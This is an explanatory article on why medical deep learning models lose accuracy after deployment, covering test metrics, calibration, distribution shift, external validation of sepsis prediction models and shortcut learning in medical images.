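# Why deep learning models fail after deployment, and how practitioners decide whether to trust them

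## What a held-out test score does and does not promise

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which developers build a predictor from many layers of simple calculations, each with its own adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers collect examples with known answers and run a training procedure that gradually changes the weights until the model's outputs come close to those answers, rather than writing rules for, say, telling a cancerous mole from a harmless one. In medicine, some such models interpret X-rays, retinal photographs and pathology slides, and others estimate which patients will develop sepsis or die in hospital.

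Before releasing a model, developers test it on examples that were not in its training data and publish its score. After deployment, when people use the model for real decisions, it often does worse than that score. Some of the reasons lie in the model and some in the place that adopts it, but they are hard to understand without knowing what the score measures.

### Training, testing and the two-by-two table

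A deep learning model usually has enough weights to fit the accidental details of its training examples along with the patterns that matter, so a high score on those examples is weak evidence that it has learned the patterns. Developers therefore split their data, usually into three sets, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. The model's weights are learned from the training set, developers monitor progress during training on the validation set, and they open the held-out test set only when training is over. The test set comes from the same source as the training data and is used to estimate how well the model predicts. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the practice became a norm in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were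 making progress.

The rest of this section uses an invented example of a model that flags photographs of skin lesions as likely melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The held-out test set has 1,000 photographs, and laboratory analysis of tissue confirmed melanoma in 100 of them.

| | Melanoma | No melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

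Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A doctor looking at a flagged photograph needs the positive predictive value. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome, which nobody knows at the moment of prediction.

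Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is a poor guide when the disease is uncommon. This model gets 890 of 1,000 cases right, but a useless model that never flagged anyone would get 900 right.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

The table depends on a threshold, because most models output a probability for each case and someone has to choose the value above which a case is flagged. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this choice should follow from the consequences of each kind of error. A threshold of 10%, for instance, means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so two models with different thresholds are hard to compare.

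The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the problem because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

If the model in the example outputs just two values, a high one for flagged photographs and a low one for the others, we can calculate the AUROC by hand. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a melanoma with a harmless lesion. The melanoma has the higher score in 80 × 810 = 64,800 of these pairs. The two scores are equal in 23,400, and by convention each tie counts as half. The harmless lesion scores higher in the remaining 1,800. The AUROC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85.

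That calculation did not use the probabilities themselves. Suppose the model outputs 47% for each of the 170 flagged photographs and 2.4% for each of the 830 unflagged ones. These probabilities match the observed frequencies of melanoma in the two groups (80 of 170 and 20 of 830), and this kind of match is called calibration. Now suppose the model outputs 90% and 30% instead. The order of the cases has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.85, and with a threshold of 50% the table is also the same. But the probabilities now add up to 402 expected melanomas when there were 100, and a doctor who biopsies anyone above 10% would biopsy all 1,000 patients.

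Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the probabilities from an ovarian cancer risk model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, yet even a woman at extreme risk would then be advised against the more thorough operation. Statisticians can often repair poor calibration by rescaling the outputs, provided they have outcomes from the place where the model will be used. Rescaling that keeps the order of cases cannot improve the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues also say that no AUROC threshold can establish that a model is useful, because usefulness depends on how harmful each of the two kinds of error is.

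### What the average error estimates

Why should results on 1,000 stored photographs tell anyone about the next patient? The answer rests on an idealisation. Imagine that every case, meaning an input *X* with its correct answer *Y*, is a random draw from one large, fixed population of possible cases. Call that population the training distribution, *P*. Write *f* for the model and ℓ for a rule that scores one prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Then, for *n* held-out cases,

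$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

The left side is the average error on the held-out test set, which is 110 mistakes in 1,000 cases, or 11%, in the example. The right side is the expected error, the average error the model would have over an unlimited supply of new cases from *P*. Sensitivity is the same kind of average, taken over only the melanomas.

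Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are together sufficient for the step from left to right. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 cases, the 11% error rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way at the 95% level. The sensitivity is estimated from only 100 melanomas, so its margin is about eight points.

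A test set can easily lose its independence from training. Developers who check the test score, adjust the model and check again are in effect training on the test data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how much error this can introduce. If developers fix *k* models before looking at *n* test cases, the error in the estimates is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If they use earlier scores to select and combine models, the bias can reach the order of √(*k* / *n*). For 100 models and 10,000 test cases, leaving constants aside, the error is about 2 percentage points in the first case and up to 10 in the second. The larger figure is a worst case, and the paper derives much tighter limits for models that closely resemble one another.

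All of this concerns *P*. The cases the model is used on come from a distribution *Q*, which does not appear in the formula. The held-out score carries over if *Q* equals *P*. Otherwise, the expected error under *Q* is a separate quantity that nobody has measured. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from *P*. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step to other distributions as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. Castro and colleagues note that without any assumption about how *P* and *Q* differ, performance in use can be arbitrarily poor.

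*P* can also be narrower than the model's name suggests. Doctors send a skin lesion for biopsy only when it looks suspicious. A data set of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses therefore contains only suspicious lesions, and a high score on it is weak evidence of how well the model will do on the ordinary moles people might photograph at home.

### Three ways in which the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, *P*(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *Q*(*X*, *Y*). Researchers have named many varieties, but someone deciding whether to use a diagnostic model mostly needs to know whether the change is in the inputs, in how common the disease is, or in what counts as the disease, because the remedies differ.

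Engineers cannot calculate from a held-out test score how a change in inputs will affect a model. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera that renders colour differently. The patients, their lesions and the correct diagnoses stay the same, but every photograph changes a little. Castro and colleagues call this acquisition shift. They treat an image as an imperfect measurement of the body, and the new camera changes that measurement. The effect on the model could be nil or ruinous. Engineers can try to bring the new images closer to the old ones, for example by standardising brightness, but someone then has to test the model on photographs from the new camera.

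The frequency of melanoma changes when the skin model moves from a specialist clinic, where 10% of the photographs show it, to a general practice, where 1% do. If sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, then among 1,000 patients the model flags 8 of the 10 melanomas and 99 of the 990 harmless lesions. The positive predictive value falls from 47% to 7.5%, with no change in the model or its AUROC. The model's stated probabilities are now wrong too, because a patient to whom it assigns a 47% risk has a true risk of 7.5%. *Shift Happens* describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when the starting frequency changes. The odds of melanoma before anyone looks at the photograph drop from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. Dividing the flagged patient's odds of 80:90 by 11 gives 0.081, or a probability of 7.5%.

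That correction assumes that melanomas in general practice look like those in the specialist clinic, and they may not. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues more generally that the prevalence of a disease's causes is what varies from place to place, although people speak of the prevalence of the disease itself. If general practitioners see melanomas earlier, when they are smaller and paler, sensitivity will fall too, and measuring the drop will require data from general practice.

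The relation between a model's input and the correct answer can change. Suppose that pathologists adopt a broader definition of melanoma, and 50 of the 900 lesions that used to count as harmless now count as cancer. The model had flagged 10 of those 50. The images and the model's outputs are the same as before, but it now catches 90 melanomas out of 150, so its sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 60%. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift; others call it concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest type of shift for any predictive model, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answer. Fixing the problem is slow because experts have to relabel at least some of the data under the new definition.

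In practice, the changes occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed with a high-resolution research scanner and mostly younger patients. The hospital that wants to use it has ordinary scanners and older patients, so both the inputs and the population differ. A model trained on data from both scanner types and both patient groups might learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer.

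### Who has to decide, and the order of the checks

From here on, "practitioner" means someone who would rely on the model at work or answer for its use, such as a clinician, an engineer or a manager. Practitioners seldom built the model themselves. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a nurse whose pager goes off at two in the morning because software has flagged possible sepsis in a patient who seems well. It is the third such alert of the shift. The nurse has seconds to decide whether to believe it, has probably never seen the data behind the model, and is responsible for what happens next. The paper recommends that clinicians ask several questions before trusting such a tool, including whether its developers studied patients like theirs, how the developers defined the answer the model predicts, what the alternative is, and who bears the consequences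 when the model is wrong.

Practitioners, or their institution on their behalf, can look for answers in roughly this order, starting with stored data and involving live decisions only near the end.

1. Test the finished, unchanged model on data from a new site, period or population that played no part in its development. This is external validation.
2. Find out which features the model relies on, in case one of them is a shortcut: a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no dependable link to it in use.
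3. Run stress tests, each of which checks one behaviour that the intended use requires and the held-out test set does not check.
4. Retrain the model with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the initial weights. Under what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, one training procedure can return many models with equal held-out scores and different behaviour elsewhere.
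5. Compare the model with the method already in use, which may be a simple risk score or a person's judgement.
6. Try it in the workplace, starting with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the people who make the decisions.
7. Monitor it after launch for drift, meaning distribution shift that builds up while the model is in use, and withdraw it if it fails.

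Few practitioners can do all of this themselves. Retraining needs the developer's code and data, and a small clinic may not have enough past cases for a useful external validation. Practitioners can still ask for the results. Abdelqader and colleagues say clinicians should demand several things from vendors and health systems, including validation data broken down by patient group, a monitoring plan, and a documented procedure for switching the tool off.

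## Testing the model on data from a new site

Before anyone relies on a model, a hospital can test it on records of its own past patients, which is called external validation. Staff already know those patients' outcomes, so they can compare them with the model's outputs without affecting anyone's care.

Most of the evidence below concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, and many US hospitals use software meant to warn doctors sooner. Researchers have tested some of these products several times and got very different results, so it is worth looking closely at what each test measured.

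### How to set up the test

The hospital first freezes the model, which means keeping the weights and everything around them unchanged, including how the software fills in missing blood results. If staff adjust the model after a disappointing score, they need new patients for the next test. Some vendors recommend fine-tuning, which is a little extra training on local records before use. A hospital can validate a fine-tuned model by tuning it on older records and testing it on newer ones, but the result applies only to the tuned model.

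Testers also have to write down what counts as a positive case before seeing any results. A laboratory can determine whether a mole was a melanoma, but no such test exists for sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to the medical record. Different rules give different answers about who had sepsis and when it began. In a 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the discrimination, precision and warning time of one locally trained sepsis model varied considerably with the definition of sepsis.

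Analysts also need to choose the unit of analysis. A sepsis model typically outputs a new score for each patient every 15 minutes or every hour. Analysts can treat every score as a separate prediction and check whether sepsis follows within, say, four hours. Or they can keep only the highest score from each hospital stay and check whether the patient developed sepsis at any point after it. The second method is more forgiving, because an alert three days early still counts as a success.

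The alert threshold should come from the vendor's recommendation or from older local data. If staff choose it after looking at the test results, they can pick whichever value makes the model look best.

The number of positive cases limits how precisely a hospital can estimate the model's sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly 370 patients who had the disease. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, that takes about 5,300 admissions. At 2% it takes about 18,400, which may be more than a small hospital sees in a year.

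The validation report should cover discrimination (how well the model ranks patients, usually measured by AUROC), calibration, and alert load, meaning how many alerts staff would receive and what share would be true. Published validations often report the AUROC first, but the alert load is what nurses have to deal with.

### What a pass on one axis supports

Test data can differ from training data in time, place, device or population, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. If a model does well on later patients at the hospital that developed it, it has handled whatever changed there in the meantime. But the hospital probably still has the same laboratory, most of the same equipment and the same habits about when to order a blood test, so the result is little guide to how the model will perform at a hospital with different habits. Similarly, a test at ten new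 hospitals using records from a single year cannot show how the model will perform after doctors adopt a new definition of the disease.

Tests often change several things at once, which makes even a good result hard to interpret. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, trained a deep model on patients admitted to Duke University's hospital through the emergency department in 2014 and 2015, 19.0% of whom developed sepsis. They then tested it on everyone who came to the emergency department in 2018, whether or not the hospital admitted them, and only 6.4% of this group developed sepsis. The model ranked patients by risk more accurately in the later group, probably in part because many people who visit an emergency department and go home are plainly not septic and so are easy to rank below those who are. The test showed that the model could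 handle the group Duke planned to use it on, but not how much of the change in performance came from the three-year gap and how much from the different population.

Models that detect eye disease remain particularly weak at handling images from different devices. In *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection*, Oladele, Alimi and Olugbara (2026) describe models that reach about 99% accuracy on one public collection of retinal scans but were not tested on any other. They judge that screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is closest to being ready for clinical use, especially when the model only has to decide whether a patient needs referral. They consider use across different devices to be at the research stage.

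The best-known estimate of how much performance a model loses when it moves to a new hospital comes from radiology. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) collected 83 studies covering 86 algorithms that had both an internal and an external test. Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 70 of the 86 (81%) scored lower on the external data.

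That headline figure includes some very small drops. The area under the curve changed by less than 0.05 in either direction for 46.5% of the algorithms. It fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 24.4%, and by 0.10 or more for a further 24.4%, a drop large enough to change a buying decision. Fewer than 5% gained 0.05 or more.

These figures may be too high or too low. The external data sets were much smaller than the development sets, so chance affected some of the scores. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a model that failed badly elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a limitation of their review. Only three of the studies collected any of their data prospectively. The review left the causes largely unexplained, although one known cause is that X-rays contain cues to the hospital that took them.

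### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells the electronic health record software that many US hospitals use, and offers prediction models with it. The first version of its sepsis model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk, with a training rule that keeps the weights small. This is simpler than a deep network, but the procedure for external validation is the same for both because it uses only a model's inputs, its outputs and what happened to the patients.

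Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on about 405,000 patient encounters. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that these came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation.

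*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6 or more, the model would have triggered alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

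Those counts are enough to rebuild the two-by-two table. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic patients and caught 843, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised false alerts in 6,128 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%. About 12% of alerts were true.

We can apply the same sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 admissions at each of two hospitals, one where sepsis is about as common as it was at Michigan and one where it is rarer.

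| Per 1,000 admissions | 7% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| True alerts (33% of them) | 23 | 7 |
| Missed cases | 47 | 13 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 980 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 158 | 167 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 13% | 4% |

Staff in the two hospitals would receive nearly the same number of alerts, 181 and 173. In the first they would check about 8 patients to find one with sepsis, and in the second about 26. Most of the alerts come from patients without sepsis, so the total hardly changes when sepsis is rarer.

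The Michigan researchers also asked how often doctors would have learned something new from an alert. Of the 843 septic patients the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Epic objected to the Michigan study. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. It also said the model would probably have identified those 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that hospital administrators could see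 the full formula and its inputs.

The threshold argument is weak because the AUROC, which was 0.63, does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed two-thirds of the septic patients and would then have missed more. The threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. The argument about tuning is stronger, and Epic later built local tuning into the product.

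Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from the definition of sepsis. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a rule that accepted diagnosis codes only alongside signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

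Timing matters because doctors often act before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. When they suspect an infection, they order a blood culture and start antibiotics, and the medical record shows both. Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. A score that rises after the doctor has prescribed them may be accurate, but the doctor already suspects the infection. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

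In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the cut-off time for including scores affected the results. They took the highest score from each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine and calculated the results three times, moving the cut-off earlier each time.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that are true |
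|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis were the same in every row, yet someone could honestly report an excellent model or one no better than chance, depending on the row they chose. The bottom row is closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, but it is also the harshest test. Scores from early in a stay are based on less information, and Kamran and colleagues found far fewer clinical orders on record at that point. Doctors might also have treated some patients on a suspicion that a good alert would have usefully confirmed. Even so, treatment or testing for sepsis came before the formal criteria were met in 84.8% of septic hospitalisations,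 so scores from after treatment or testing began can dominate an evaluation that includes them.

### Pooling the results across hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the published validations of Epic's models. For the sepsis model, three studies covering 922,754 patients at 11 sites gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The interval is entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83.

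The pooled figure supports the conclusion that the original model usually did worse than Epic reported, but it is less useful for predicting performance at a particular hospital. Nine of the 11 sites come from one large study. The other two are both Michigan Medicine, and the later cohort's dates cover the whole period of the earlier one, so the analysis probably counts many of the same patients twice. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 among the nine hospitals in the large study.

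Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. In Patel and colleagues' table, the model scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. One explanation the researchers offer is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients.

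This complicates the alert calculation above, because the 2% column uses the same sensitivity and specificity even though sepsis is rarer. If a hospital has less sepsis because its patients are generally healthier, specificity may well be higher there, and more than 4% of alerts would be for patients with sepsis. The calculation is a reasonable starting point for a hospital with no data of its own, but a hospital with local records can use those instead.

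Responding to the meta-analysis in a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. The company said its current sepsis model can be customised locally and has been independently validated at four health systems.

### The newer version

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are still not deep learning. This method builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 still had the original.

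The validation Epic referred to is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). They collected data on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on, so the study shows how the model performs when a hospital sets it up as Epic intends, but not how it performs without tuning.

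The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a marked worsening in organ function around the time of a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and given at least two doses of antibiotics. They set the threshold separately at each site so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
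|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, four hours ahead | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Share of alerted encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model is a real improvement. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the original model silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at every site and every threshold. The original, which became notorious for its AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in this study. At one site, under a different definition of sepsis, it scored slightly above the top of Epic's own range.

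The threshold row shows that even after local tuning, the same score did not mean the same thing at every hospital, so copying another hospital's settings is risky. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to alert at a score of 14, while Emory could wait until 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%, and it would have needed its own data to find out how many fewer.

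Of the four sites, MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, and Michigan's rate was more than twice as high. Yet a larger share of alerts were correct at MetroHealth because the model's specificity was much higher there. The model did better at the sites that included community or safety-net hospitals, where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. At the two specialist centres, more cases developed later in the stay, among patients with more complicated conditions.

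The researchers counted individual predictions and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would still have had to deal with or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each true one. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a complete blood count, a routine blood test, and excluded those who became septic in that hour. At Michigan, that removed 30.1% of septic encounters. Catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis cases, although it is debatable whether any model could give useful warning about a patient who is already septic on arrival.

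The other concern is that the alerts were live. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet a definition of sepsis that depends on those orders, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the switch and found no significant difference. But all four sites had previously used alerts from the old model, so the same effect may have raised the earlier rates somewhat too.

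### Sepsis Watch at four new emergency departments

The deep model that Bedoya and colleagues developed at Duke became Sepsis Watch, which the hospital has run since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, a deep network that processes measurements in order and carries information forward from one hour to the next. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025) ran it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

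The model had scored 0.882 on held-out patients from the development period at Duke, and 0.943 on the later group that included everyone in the emergency department. It therefore maintained its performance in a different state and type of hospital, more than four years after its training data, and during a pandemic.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, describes the method in more detail. The model ran every hour for the first 36 hours of each visit. An alert counted as true only if the patient met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours. Each alert silenced further alerts for the next eight hours. At a sensitivity of 60%, between 16% and 24% of alerts were true.

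The model had its highest AUROC, 0.960, at Green, an emergency department with no hospital attached, but Green also had the lowest share of true alerts at that sensitivity. When Valan and colleagues instead set the thresholds so that 20% of alerts would be true at every site, the model caught 76.2% of septic patients at the largest department and only 27.0% at Green. This would be expected if sepsis is rare at Green. A manager comparing sites by AUROC would have ranked first the site where the alerts were least useful. The daily alert counts in the earlier version are harder to use, because it gives both 7 and 29 a day for the largest department at the same 20%.

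The tests that produced the 0.906 to 0.960 range and the 0.63 from Michigan were too different to show that deep learning generalizes better to new sites than logistic regression.

| | Epic, first version | Epic, second version | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Wong, Otles and colleagues | Wong, Currey and colleagues | Valan and colleagues |
| Patients | Hospitalised adults, one health system | Emergency and hospitalised adults, four systems | Emergency arrivals, four sites, first 36 hours |
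| Sepsis definition | Surveillance criteria, or codes plus clinical signs | Sepsis-3 | Signs of inflammation, blood culture order and organ damage |
| Local tuning | No | Yes | None reported |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.906 to 0.960 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12%, at 33% sensitivity | 13% to 26%, at 60% sensitivity | 16% to 24%, at 60% sensitivity |

The difference in patients favours Sepsis Watch. Sepsis already present when patients arrive at an emergency department seems easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, as the results for Epic's second version also suggest. Emergency departments also see many people with minor complaints, which raises the AUROC.

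The outcome definition may matter even more. Duke trained Sepsis Watch to detect sepsis defined by signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and organ damage. Summa used the same definition, so its test changed only the hospital. Epic trained its first model on a definition based on billing codes and the time of treatment. Michigan tested that model against a different definition, so its test changed both the hospital and what counted as sepsis.

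The type of model seems to explain only a small part of the gap. When Bedoya and colleagues trained a penalised logistic regression on the same Duke patients, with the same definition of sepsis, it reached 0.822 against 0.88 for the deep network. That advantage is useful but much smaller than the difference between the Michigan and Summa results. At a sensitivity of 60%, Epic's second version and Sepsis Watch also have similar shares of true alerts, although the counting rules differ. An Epic alert counted as true if it came at any time before sepsis began, while a Sepsis Watch alert counted only if sepsis began within 12 hours.

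Sepsis Watch also hasn't been put through the test on which Epic's first model did worst, which excludes scores from after doctors had begun to act. Valan and colleagues kept those scores and measured warning time until patients met the sepsis criteria, an average of about three and a half to five hours depending on the site. The sepsis definition includes a blood culture order and the model's inputs include medications, both of which reflect what doctors already suspected. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop the model, whereas the Michigan team was testing another organisation's product.

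A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients, with one definition of sepsis and one way of counting alerts. It would also repeat the analysis using only scores from before treatment. Valan and colleagues say they could not include Epic's model because they had no access to it, and that comparing several products would have required further contracts and possible costs.

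## Finding out which features the model relies on

A hospital that has tested a model on its own past patients may still not know whether the model was responding to the disease or to a shortcut. If the hospital's records contain the same shortcut as the training data, the model's score will hold only as long as the shortcut keeps predicting the disease. The cases below all involve medical images, which researchers can alter to see how the model's output changes.

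### How training produces a shortcut

Doctors sometimes mark the skin with violet surgical ink before they remove a lesion. In the invented skin-lesion example, they do so more often when the lesion looks dangerous. The model's training set has 1,000 photographs, with ink beside 70 of the 100 melanomas and 90 of the 900 harmless lesions.

At the start, the model outputs 10% for every photograph, which is the overall rate of melanoma. The training procedure then works out how the average error *L* would change if it adjusted each weight. Let *w* be a weight that raises the output when there is ink in the picture. With the usual error measure for probabilities, the effect of a small increase in *w* is

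$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)\,c_i$$

Here *p* is the model's output for a photograph, *y* is 1 for melanoma and 0 otherwise, and *c* is 1 if there is ink and 0 otherwise. Only the 160 inked photographs contribute to the sum. Their outputs add up to 16, but 70 of them show melanoma, so the result is (16 − 70) / 1,000 = −0.054. The negative sign means that a larger *w* lowers the error, so the procedure increases *w*. It stops when the outputs for inked photographs average 44%, which is 70 out of 160.

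The formula doesn't depend on why ink and melanoma occur together. An irregular border, which is a real sign of melanoma, would enter the calculation in the same way. A deep network learns to detect ink with many weights rather than a single one, but each of them changes for the same reason.

The held-out test set comes from the same clinic, so it contains the same ink. If a share *a* of positive cases and a share *b* of negative cases carry a cue, a model that used only that cue would have

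$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

If *a* is 70% and *b* is 10%, a model that ignores the lesion has an AUROC of 0.80. In a clinic where nurses mark every lesion before photographing it, *a* and *b* are both 100% and the AUROC is 0.5.

Ink on the skin is a problem for such models. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, used three sets of images of 130 lesions each to examine how markings affect a deep network. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so that it flagged more harmless moles. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe. A clinic that knows about this error can avoid it by photographing the lesion before anyone marks the skin.

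### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

A model can rely on which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

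| Training images | AUROC on new images from the same source | AUROC at the other training hospital | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | n/a | 0.815 |

The network's higher score of 0.931 came from comparisons between hospitals rather than from more varied training data. When Zech and colleagues scored the same network on each hospital separately, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network can raise its combined score by recognising Mount Sinai images and scoring them higher. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. The formula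 above then gives an AUROC of 0.86 for a model that uses only the hospital, and Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for a trivial model of this kind.

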